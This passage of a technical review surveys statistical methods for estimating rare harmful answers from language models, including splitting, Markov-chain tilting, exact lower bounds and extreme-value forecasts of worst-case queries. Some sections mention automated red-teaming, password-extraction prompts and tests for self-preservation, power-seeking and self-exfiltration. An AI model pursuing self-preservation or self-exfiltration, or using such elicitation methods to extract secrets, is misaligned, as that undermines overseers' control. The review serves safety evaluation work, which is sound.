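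The savings are measured against counting, which isn't the best method for these events. Without any training, the method that supplied the reference values would need only about 18,000 ordinary texts to measure Gemma-2's rarest event to within 10%, and it could use the same texts for every other token. It doesn't extend to harmful answers, because no known token completes one. The single-token events are a useful test because the right answer is known, but it is unusually easy to guide a search towards them. The three-token events are probably closer to real failures, which can happen in many ways, and the savings for them were much smaller.

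The results also suggest a limit on activation steering. Yang and colleagues applied the same training to a version of the proposal that could only shift activations. On 50-token texts, this version's savings fell faster as they required more accuracy. It used a single vector trained for one token, so the result may not apply to Angell and colleagues' proposals.

### Getting the first examples of a failure

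Angell and colleagues need sets of safe and unsafe examples to build the shift, and then harmful answers to tune it, because the tuning formula uses only those. Both are easy to get for well-known kinds of harm, where examples are plentiful and the shifted model soon produces more. They would be much harder to get for a failure that nobody has seen, such as an unexpected sequence of actions by an agent.

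Twisted sequential Monte Carlo has a similar requirement. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends a group of partial answers together, copying the most promising and dropping others. A "twist" function scores each partial answer, and the method uses weights to correct for the copying. The ideal score is the probability that the answer will end in a hit. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. Before the first token, the ideal score is p, the probability the method is meant to estimate.

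The method therefore learns its twists. When the event is a yes or no, it learns them by contrasting hits with other samples, but at p = 10⁻⁷, finding each hit takes about ten million direct samples. Yang and colleagues tested a version that replaces the learned twist with their substitute score, using a two-token lookahead. On ten token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, its efficiency averaged 0.87 times that of direct sampling, because repeated copying left too few distinct partial texts. This result isn't evidence against learned twists, which they didn't test.

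Iterative Unalignment needs no examples of the failure, but it does need a substitute score, and a poor one can make the estimate badly wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that the score can safely be too broad. If an agent does damage only by gaining extra permissions and then issuing a delete command, a score that rewards all delete commands wastes some samples on harmless attempts. A score that rewards only one of several ways to cause the damage is worse, because the proposal may rarely sample the others and the estimate will be too low. In a small test with a proposal trained for one token, the error grew both when other tokens also counted as hits and when a hit required additional tokens.

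They didn't test a score for harmful answers. The score must be a smooth function of the proposal's own token probabilities, whereas a grader reads finished text. For now, the shifted model is the better choice for an evaluator who has examples of the harm. An evaluator who has never seen the failure but can describe a necessary step towards it has more reason to try training. Both approaches build the proposal for one definition of the event. Liu and colleagues warn that proposal-based methods may fail if that definition changes, for example because an evaluator adds a type of harm that the proposal rarely produces.

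## Splitting, Markov chains and exact bounds for rare harmful answers

An evaluator can study rare harmful answers without a proposal model (an altered copy of the model being tested). She can sample answers from the original model and generate more continuations of the partial answers that look dangerous. She can have the model rewrite the ending of a finished answer thousands of times. Or she can search for harmful answers and add up their exact probabilities. These methods can still miss most of the risk.

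### Copying half-written answers

Weighted Ensemble is a form of splitting that chemists have used since 1996 to simulate proteins, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. When splitting is applied to images, a Markov chain has to make the copies differ. A language model picks each token at random, so two copies of the same half-written answer soon diverge without one. The procedure is:

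1. Start N answers to the same request, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every answer by a fixed number of tokens.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups that seem about equally likely to end in harm.
4. Give each group the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's members with replacement, in proportion to weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
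5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are nearly complete, let the model finish them, and add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and five of them look likely to turn harmful. Those five have a total weight of 0.05, and the other 95 have a total weight of 0.95. Each group gets 50 places, so the 50 dangerous-looking answers now have a weight of 0.001 each, and the 50 ordinary ones have a weight of 0.019 each. The model then continues 50 dangerous-looking answers instead of five, but each one that ends in harm adds only 0.001 to the estimate rather than 0.01.

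The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, even if they are random. Let ψ be the chance that a partial answer ends in a hit if the original model finishes it, and let S be the sum of weight × ψ over all the partial answers. Before the first token, every ψ equals p, so S is p. Extending an answer changes its ψ but not the average of S, because the chance of an eventual hit is the average of the chances after each possible continuation. Copying doesn't change the average either. Each of the 95 ordinary answers gets 50/95 copies on average, and 50/95 × 0.019 is 0.01, its old weight. At the end, every ψ is either 1 or 0, so S is the estimate, and its average is still p. None of these steps depends on how the groups are formed.

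### The cost of a poor grouping

Suppose that one of the 95 ordinary-looking answers is certain to turn harmful and the other 94 are certain not to. The answer that will turn harmful should contribute 0.01. It has a (94/95)⁵⁰, or 59%, chance of getting no copies, in which case it contributes zero. Otherwise it contributes at least 0.019. Its contribution is still correct on average, but it is too low or too high in every run.

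In general, each round of copying adds a variance of

Σ W²V/n,

where the sum runs over the groups, W is a group's total weight, n is its number of places and V is the variance of ψ among its members. If all the members have the same ψ, then V is zero and copying adds no error. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to estimate ψ, only to put answers with similar values together.

Even with a perfect grouping, copying the dangerous-looking answers increases the variance from the ordinary ones, because the tokens still to come add variance in proportion to the squared weights. In the example, the total of the squared weights falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005 in the dangerous-looking group but rises from 0.0095 to 0.018 in the ordinary group. If the model then finishes every answer without another round, copying reduces the combined variance only if the dangerous-looking answers are more than about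 19 times as likely to turn harmful as the others.

Liu and colleagues first group partial answers by clustering the model's internal activations, because the first few words of an answer rarely reveal any harm. Later they group by the grader's score on the text so far. An evaluator with no access to the activations can use the score alone, as long as she can make the model continue a partial answer.

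### A twofold saving

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. A hit was a story that a classifier scored as highly toxic. For an opening about a girl who finds an old cabinet, p was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, based on 13 hits in 1,048,576 direct samples. Each estimate below used 14,336 samples. Efficiency is the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of the method.

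| Method | Standard deviation of an estimate | Estimates of zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' altered model | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.62 |
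| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |

Liu and colleagues don't give an efficiency for the last two methods, but by the same formula both are less efficient than direct sampling. The best version of Weighted Ensemble has an efficiency of 2.16, meaning it replaces about twice as many direct samples, a small saving compared with those in the car simulations. This version was also the best of several with different layers and switching points, so 2.16 probably overstates its efficiency slightly.

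Comparing variances may understate the method's value, though. Direct sampling usually finds no toxic story, while Weighted Ensemble nearly always gives an estimate above zero, which is more useful to an evaluator who only wants the order of magnitude.

The effective sample size greatly overstates the precision here because its formula treats the hits as independent, although many are copies that share a beginning. For the best version it was 752, which would suggest a relative error of about 4%, but the estimates scattered by about 160% of the true value. An evaluator should judge the precision by repeating the whole run.

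The second test used StrongREJECT requests, with 1,024 answers per estimate and five runs. In the three categories that Liu and colleagues highlight for Llama-3.1-8B, the risks were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to estimate by counting harmful answers directly. The Weighted Ensemble averages were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, compared with 31% to 129% for the altered model. But estimates from direct sampling with the same number of answers would have varied about as little for disinformation and less for hate speech. Weighted Ensemble estimates varied clearly less only for illegal goods, the rarest category, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points compared with 0.16 for direct sampling.

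The altered model also seems to have been a weak baseline. It was meant to write harmful answers more often than the original model, but it wrote them less often for disinformation (2.3% against 2.6%) and hate speech (1.9% against 3.8%). Angell and colleagues achieved a 10- to 20-fold saving with their own tuning, so these results are weak evidence of how their method performs at its best.

### Changing the definition of harm

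The weights in Weighted Ensemble don't depend on the event. The weighted answers represent everything the original model might write, so if the definition of harm changes, the evaluator can regrade the same answers and add up the weights of those that count as harmful under the new one to get another unbiased estimate.

To test how well samples can be reused, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off from 5 to 3 after sampling. For a story about a rhinoceros, this raised p from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Reused samples from the two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of p.

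This was a fairly easy test, because a story that scores 3 for toxicity probably resembles one that scores 5. A new kind of harm, such as fraud, could be a harder test. In the example with 100 partial answers, the ordinary group shrinks from 95 answers to at most 50 distinct ones. If the new harm arises mainly in that group, the reused sample will give a less precise estimate than direct sampling, though still an unbiased one.

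### A Markov chain over whole answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with complete answers. They aim to sample from a tilted distribution,

g(x) = f(x) × e^(λs(x)) / Z(λ),

where f is the original model's distribution, s(x) is the answer's score, λ is the strength of the tilt and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wu and Hilton's chain sampler tilts the distribution of inputs in the same way. Here the prompt is fixed, and each move of the chain changes the answer:

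1. Cut the current answer at a random position.
2. Let the original model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new answer if its score is at least as high. If the score has dropped by d, keep the new answer with probability e^(−λd) and otherwise return to the old one.

The last step doesn't involve the model's probabilities. A likely ending has a high probability under g, but the model also proposes it more often, and the two effects cancel. The evaluator can therefore run the chain even if she sees only the model's text. If answers vary in length, the rule needs an extra factor to account for that.

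She raises λ in stages, so that each stage starts from answers typical of a slightly weaker tilt. She then pools the answers from all the stages and gives each one the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σₖ [aₖ e^(λₖs(x)) / Z(λₖ)],

where aₖ is the share of answers from stage k. The values of Z are unknown, but each is an average that the pooled answers can estimate, so a program solves for all of them together. Chemists call this the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. It works only if neighbouring stages produce overlapping ranges of scores. Dorman and colleagues also add 200,000 direct samples, which act as a defensive mixture. They make up about 3% of the pool, so no weight can exceed about 35.

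### Unreadable children's stories

Dorman and colleagues used TinyStories-8M, an even smaller story model, and had it write 100 tokens after an opening about a rhinoceros. They scored the stories on log-probability and on a readability index, which estimates how old a reader needs to be, but didn't measure harm. Hard-to-read text stands in for misbehaviour because the model was trained on stories for young children.

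The chains produced about 8 million stories using roughly as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, because each move rewrites only half a story on average. At the extremes of both scores, the reweighted estimates reached densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Dorman and colleagues show these estimates only as plots, and no independent check confirms the lowest values. Doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by almost 100%, so the researchers trust only their order of magnitude.

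Many of the least readable stories repeated a single syllable dozens of times, and the model gave this text a high probability although nothing like it appears in children's books. A developer could filter out such stories by counting repeated tokens, which takes less computation than scoring readability.

The method needs a score with many possible values. A yes-or-no grader gives a harmless answer that nearly turned harmful the same score as any other harmless answer, so the score can't guide the chain toward harmful ones. For safety tests, Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute such as a count of suspicious words. Strongly tilted chains also got stuck in repetitive text, because they rejected almost every new ending for scoring lower.

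The opening of an answer is especially hard to change because the chain rarely cuts near the start, and when it does, it discards nearly everything that produced the high score. This could be a serious problem for harmful answers, since the first few words often determine whether a model complies or refuses.

### The chain against a trained proposal

Yang and colleagues tested the chain on five of their single-token events, with GPT-2 Small writing ten tokens. The chain used the same substitute score that guides their proposal's training. Each chain estimate used 128,000 answers.

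| Event probability | Hits expected from 128,000 direct samples | Estimate from the chain | Estimate from the trained proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the chain finds no hits for events with probability below about 10⁻⁵, which is true of this experiment but isn't a fixed limit of the method. The chain made hits 1.7 times as common for the first event and 5.8 times as common for the second. If it had also made hits 5.8 times as common for the third, 128,000 answers would have contained 1.3 hits on average, so finding none would not be surprising. The two rarest events are stronger evidence for their conclusion, because the chain would have had to make hits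 about 70 and 540 times as common to produce even one on average.

Yang and colleagues ran each chain for only 1,219 moves per stage, compared with 40,000 for Dorman and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also used the same ten tilts for every event, without tuning them. A stronger tilt might have found the missing tokens, or it might have caused the chains to get stuck.

The comparison is still a fair test of efficiency at this budget. By Yang and colleagues' accounting, the chain used 1.38 times as much computation as training a proposal and drawing 128 answers from it, and the trained proposal made all five events common. They also warn that chains can pass the usual convergence check, which tests whether separate chains agree, without producing any hits.

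### Adding up the harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on p with no sampling error. They treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model's token probabilities give the exact chance of reaching any point in the tree.

Their key assumption is that a harmful partial answer stays harmful whatever follows it. Suppose the grader flags a 12-token opening that the model writes with probability 3 × 10⁻⁹. Every answer that starts this way counts as a hit, so p is at least 3 × 10⁻⁹, and there is no need to examine the continuations. If the search then finds a different harmful opening with probability 10⁻⁹, the bound rises to 4 × 10⁻⁹. The sum can't exceed p, because it includes only part of the harmful probability and counts no answer twice.

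The search decides where to look by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples and steering towards the harmful ones. If this guidance is poor, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is lower but still valid. The probabilities in the sum come from the original model, so the method can't overestimate by happening to draw one sample with a large weight, as importance sampling can.

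The bound can fail if the grader flags harmless text, because the sum can then exceed the true chance of harm. It can also fail if later text changes the verdict, for example when an answer quotes a dangerous claim and then refutes it. An evaluator can avoid this second problem by counting only complete answers, but the bound will be much smaller. She also has to use the same sampling settings as in deployment, since a different temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more or less common) changes every probability in the tree.

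### Why the sum gives no upper bound

The branches that the search hasn't visited could all be harmful or all be harmless. To get an upper bound, the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtract the total from 1. Only complete answers would count, because an answer that starts harmlessly can still turn harmful, and most complete answers are very improbable. If each token has a probability of one half, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The approach could work for a model that nearly always gives the same short refusal. Even then, proving that p is below one in a million would mean listing harmless answers that cover more than 99.9999% of the probability.

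The usual alternative for a lower bound is the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose lower limit is zero until the first hit. After one hit in 10,000 answers, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If p is 10⁻⁹, the evaluator would need about a billion answers on average to see one hit, whereas the tree search needs to find only one sufficiently probable harmful opening. The Clopper-Pearson limit is also too high in up to 2.5% of experiments, and it can fall as more results come in, whereas the sum over branches can only rise.

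Sampling is better when harm is common but takes many forms. Suppose p is 1% and the grader can't recognise a harmful answer until its fiftieth token. If each token has a probability of one half, each harmful opening has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and finding 10,000 of them gives a lower bound on p of only 9 × 10⁻¹². With 10,000 direct samples, the evaluator would expect about 100 hits and a lower confidence limit of about 0.8%.

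An evaluator can take her lower bound from the sum over branches and her upper bound from the Clopper-Pearson interval. Because the sum is never too high, she can allow the full 5% error at the upper end of the interval, which gives an upper bound of 3/n after n clean answers instead of 3.7/n. With 10,000 clean answers and the two harmful openings above, she can say that p is between 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. The lower bound refutes a claim that the model never gives a harmful answer to this prompt, but the upper bound is still about 75,000 times the lower one.

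## Forecasting the worst of many queries from a small test

A developer who has estimated the risk of a harmful answer to each query in a test may still not know how risky the worst query will be after release. A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss one that comes up once in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst query's risk from the riskiest queries in the test. They measure a query's risk by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the target behaviour when it answers the query once. Angell and colleagues write this probability as Q(c).

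The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

### The distribution of a maximum

Suppose each query's score is drawn independently from one distribution, and F(x) is the probability that a score is at most x. The highest of n scores is at most x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. This formula is exact, but using it requires knowing F at scores that may be higher than any in the test.

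The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem narrows the possibilities. Suppose that, after some shifting and rescaling, the distribution of the maximum settles into a fixed shape as n grows. Apart from its location and scale, that shape must then be

G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

where ξ depends on the tail of F. Heavy tails such as the Pareto distribution's have a positive ξ, and distributions with a firm upper limit, such as the uniform, have a negative one. The normal, lognormal and exponential distributions all have ξ = 0, where the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution.

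For example, suppose n scores are drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Each score exceeds ln n + x with probability e^(−x)/n, so all n scores stay below that level with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. The maximum therefore rises by about ln 10, or 2.3, each time n grows tenfold.

An analyst can fit this theory to data in two ways. She can divide the data into blocks and fit the highest value in each, as hydrologists do with the worst flood of each year, or she can set a threshold and fit the amounts by which values exceed it. If the threshold is high, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same ξ. This distribution is exponential when ξ = 0. Using a threshold usually wastes less data. For example, if 1,000 queries are divided into ten blocks and the two riskiest fall in the same block,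 fitting the block maxima discards one of them.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues use the threshold approach with ξ fixed at 0. They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which has no upper limit, unlike p. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ has a score of −3.14, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37. If the excesses are exponential, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The forecast extends that line:

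1. Measure p for m test queries and convert the results to scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of all possible queries that would score above the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. For n deployed queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability: q(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

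The result, q(n), is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. (The paper prints a minus sign before b in the fourth step, which doesn't follow from the equation for the line.)

The paper's main example goes from 1,000 test queries to 100,000 deployed ones. It gives no fitted slope, so suppose for illustration that a = −8.0 and b = −27.9. The fitted line then gives these values:

| Number of queries, n | Score, ψ(n) | Elicitation probability, q(n) |
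|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | −2.62 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The riskiest query in the test would produce the behaviour about once in a million answers, but the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is about once in 2,400. The forecast follows a power law in which −ln q(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), where q(n) is the probability that the riskiest of n queries produces the behaviour. Here, −ln q(n) shrinks by a quarter each time n grows tenfold.

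Even the most efficient estimate of the slope from ten scores has a relative error of about a third. If the slope were −6 and the line still gave 10⁻⁶ at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 would be 1.6 × 10⁻³, about four times higher.

The same line supplies forecasts of three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and its forecast is q(n). The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. In the example, a query above 1% would come up about once in 6.5 million. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

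1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

### Tests on Claude models

For the misuse tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues ran these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, or one key word in that sentence. They then made forecasts from a small random sample of the queries and checked them against a much larger set.

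They also tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying its own parameters elsewhere). Here the 100,000 inputs were system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a chatbot for a job such as sales or medicine. The model answered 107 multiple-choice questions, and the elicitation probability was its chance of choosing the misaligned option.

The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, so ordinary queries influence the forecast of the worst one. The errors below are average differences in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten on average.

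| Forecast | Test queries | Deployed queries | Error of the tail line | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst query | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 100–1,000 | – | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choice, worst prompt | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice, behaviour frequency | 100–1,000 | – | 1.0 | 4.1 |

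The tail line beats the baseline in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The paper reports 72% across its settings. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of those misses hardly matter, because the fixed sentences had probabilities as low as about 10⁻⁴⁰, and a forecast of 10⁻³⁵ would lead to the same decision.

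The tail line's forecast of the worst misuse query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if its forecasts are too low 50% of the time. But at least one of n queries exceeds q(n) about 63% of the time, so even a perfect forecast of q(n) would be too low that often. The method therefore overestimates more than a comparison of 34% with 50% suggests, though overestimating is the safer error for a developer.

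For misaligned choices, the method's advantage over the baseline shrinks when no system prompt in the test made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the average absolute error in the highest probability was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

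The forecasts can also guide automated red-teaming. Jones and colleagues used them to predict which would find a riskier query on a fixed budget: many attempts by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, against 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. Accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

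### Tails that aren't straight

Jones and colleagues give two reasons to expect a straight line. The first is that, for many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. This doesn't guarantee a straight line, because the tail of such a distribution can still curve. The second is that trying more queries resembles training a model for longer, which lowers its average loss along a power law, but this is only an analogy.

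For example, one draw in 100 from a standard normal distribution exceeds 2.33, and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A straight line through these points gives 4.62 for one in 100,000, but the correct value is 4.26, and a draw exceeds 4.62 only about once in 500,000. For one in a billion, the line gives 7.67, which a draw exceeds about once in 10¹⁴. For tails heavier than exponential, the line is too low. If a draw exceeds x with probability S = 1/x², the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values are 10 and 31.6. The line then gives 75 for one in 100,000, but the correct value is 316.

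This matters because the tests stop at 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice as far as their longest forecasts. A bend in the plot that is too slight to see over two or three orders of magnitude can largely determine the result over six.

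Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the forecast's error into several parts. One is a bias that occurs even if the tail is perfectly straight. The ten highest scores are on average a little rarer than their ranks suggest, especially the top one, so the fitted line rises too steeply. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the forecast score is too high by about 2.1/|a| on average, according to the paper's first version (May 2026). In the worked example that is 0.26, enough to turn a true q(n) of 4 × 10⁻⁴ into a forecast of about 2.5 × 10⁻³. Adjusting the ranks can remove this bias, but not the random variation around it.

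Another part of the error comes from the bend in the tail, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. However, the first version of the paper reports tests of one small model on five kinds of score, forecasting from 5,000 prompts to 50,000. Those forecasts were too high on average for four of the five, including the probability of an offensive first word. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on details such as the size of the test and the number of scores in the fit, so a developer can't correct for it by always adjusting the forecast one way.

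### Dangerous queries missing from the test

Unlike a bend in the tail, a separate group of dangerous queries may leave no trace in the test data. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them may be perfectly straight. Other ways of extrapolating those scores would do no better, unless ordinary scores happen to carry information about the trick.

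Direct sampling also misses the group, but its upper bound allows for the possibility that the group exists. If none of 1,000 tested queries is dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of dangerous queries. The forecast is a much stronger claim based on the same test, and it depends on the assumption that the riskiest deployed queries resemble the riskiest tested ones.

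Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the deployment set, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. Fine-tuning could make the forecasts accurate by making the model riskier, so their method blocks any increase in a prompt's score.

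They tried this in a game where the model must not reveal a password in its system prompt. The pool contained so few prompts optimised to extract the password that a test set usually missed them. On passwords that the model hadn't seen in training, fine-tuning for forecasts cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to keep the password secret cut it by a factor of less than 6 and changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts far more. In a grid-based navigation task with rare traps, fine-tuning for forecasts cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as training for better performance. Gains were smaller on toxic WildChat prompts, where one small model's squared error typically fell by a factor of about three. In the first version's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the factor was only 1.4 over three runs.

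The password results show that the repair can work for a kind of attack already in the training pool. It may not work for a kind nobody has thought of, because training can only adjust the scores of prompts that someone has collected. A developer who has examples of the rare attack can measure its success rate directly, and then only needs to know how often users will try it.

Deployed queries may also come from a different distribution than the test queries. In Jones and colleagues' misuse tests, one model generated all the queries about a given substance, both tested and deployed, from a single instruction. Real attackers vary their methods and learn from failed attempts. A small trial release gives more realistic queries, but users may change their behaviour as a model improves. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using the highest elicitation probabilities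 seen so far. This would reveal a gradual change, though an attacker with a new method might succeed before the next forecast.

### Measuring the scores

The probability of a fixed sentence is quick to compute, but that sentence is only one of many ways to give the same harmful information. Jones and colleagues therefore also ran a smaller test that counted an answer as a hit if it contained a key word for the substance. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries 100 times, or 500 times if few queries produced a hit. Forecasts for the worst query were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployed query would be no worse than the worst tested one.

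When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above it in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This detection rate does not count false alarms, so a method that always predicted a crossing would score 100%.

Repeated sampling also distorts the highest scores, which the forecast depends on most. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the model answers each of them 100 times. About five queries will produce two or more hits and appear to have a risk of at least 2%, and the rest of the top ten will appear to have a risk of 1%. The fitted line would then describe only sampling noise, since all the queries are equally risky. In the test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tested and deployed queries had the same kind of sampling noise, so the accurate forecasts there show that the method predicts the highest measured probability,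 which may be well above the highest true one.

More answers per query would reduce the noise. Jones and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping queries that clearly won't reach the top ten, or using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues propose replacing the fixed sentences with their altered-model estimates, which count every harmful answer the grader recognises. But the top ten will still tend to include queries whose estimates are too high by chance, and importance sampling can produce a few very large overestimates.

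### Average and worst-case risk on unseen queries

Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the risk of queries outside the test. If n new queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, the chance that at least one has a risk above a threshold τ is

1 − P[Q(c) ≤ τ]ⁿ.

An evaluator can replace the probability in this formula with the share of tested queries at or below τ. A check of this method used the 7,725 rewordings of StrongREJECT requests that Grok-3 had written, split at random into 30% for testing and 70% to stand in for deployment. The predictions closely matched the results at different thresholds.

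This is a much easier task than Jones and colleagues' forecasts. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, so the prediction needed little extrapolation. Most requests also had rewordings in both sets, so the "unseen" queries were usually new wordings of requests already in the test set. Keeping all 25 rewordings of a request in the same set would show whether the prediction holds for new requests.

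The observed share also stops being useful when few or no tested queries are above τ, which is when extreme value theory becomes necessary. The test set had about 2,318 queries and the deployment set about 5,408. If one tested query is above τ, the predicted chance of at least one in deployment is 90%. If none is, the prediction drops to 0%. But by the rule of three, the upper bound on the share of queries above τ is then 0.13%, and at that rate the chance would be 99.9%. Fitting the tail gives a more sensible answer between these extremes, but it requires assuming the tail's shape.

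Estimating average risk doesn't require extreme value theory, because the mean of Q(c) over a random sample of queries is an unbiased estimate of the mean over the whole distribution. But a few dangerous queries can account for nearly all of the average. Suppose one query in 10,000 has a risk of 50% and the rest have a risk of one in a million. The true average is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A test of 1,000 random queries has about a 90% chance of including no dangerous ones. When that happens, the test gives an average of 10⁻⁶, about 50 times too low, even if the evaluator measures each query's risk exactly.

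## Dangerous multi-step tasks tested milestone by milestone

A model answers a query in seconds, so an evaluator can collect thousands of answers. An AI agent may need hours to attempt a task such as setting up its own server and acquiring money, and it may fail every time. Here the agent's success is the danger, so a hit is a run in which it completes the task. After 40 full runs without a hit, the upper bound on the chance of a hit per run is 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, which is far too high to be reassuring.

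Most of those 40 runs might also end at the first obstacle and provide no evidence about the later stages. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a simulated security task meant to test whether it could reuse information it had found earlier. In many of the failed runs, the model never found the information. It did so in 95.4% of runs when given a hint about how to tell the network services apart, compared with 65.5% when given a message of the same length without guidance.

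### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing each stage separately in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must pass in order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had completed all the earlier ones, and runs it there a few times. The chance of completing the whole task is then

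P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁),

where Mᵢ means passing milestone i. Multilevel splitting multiplies conditional probabilities in the same way.

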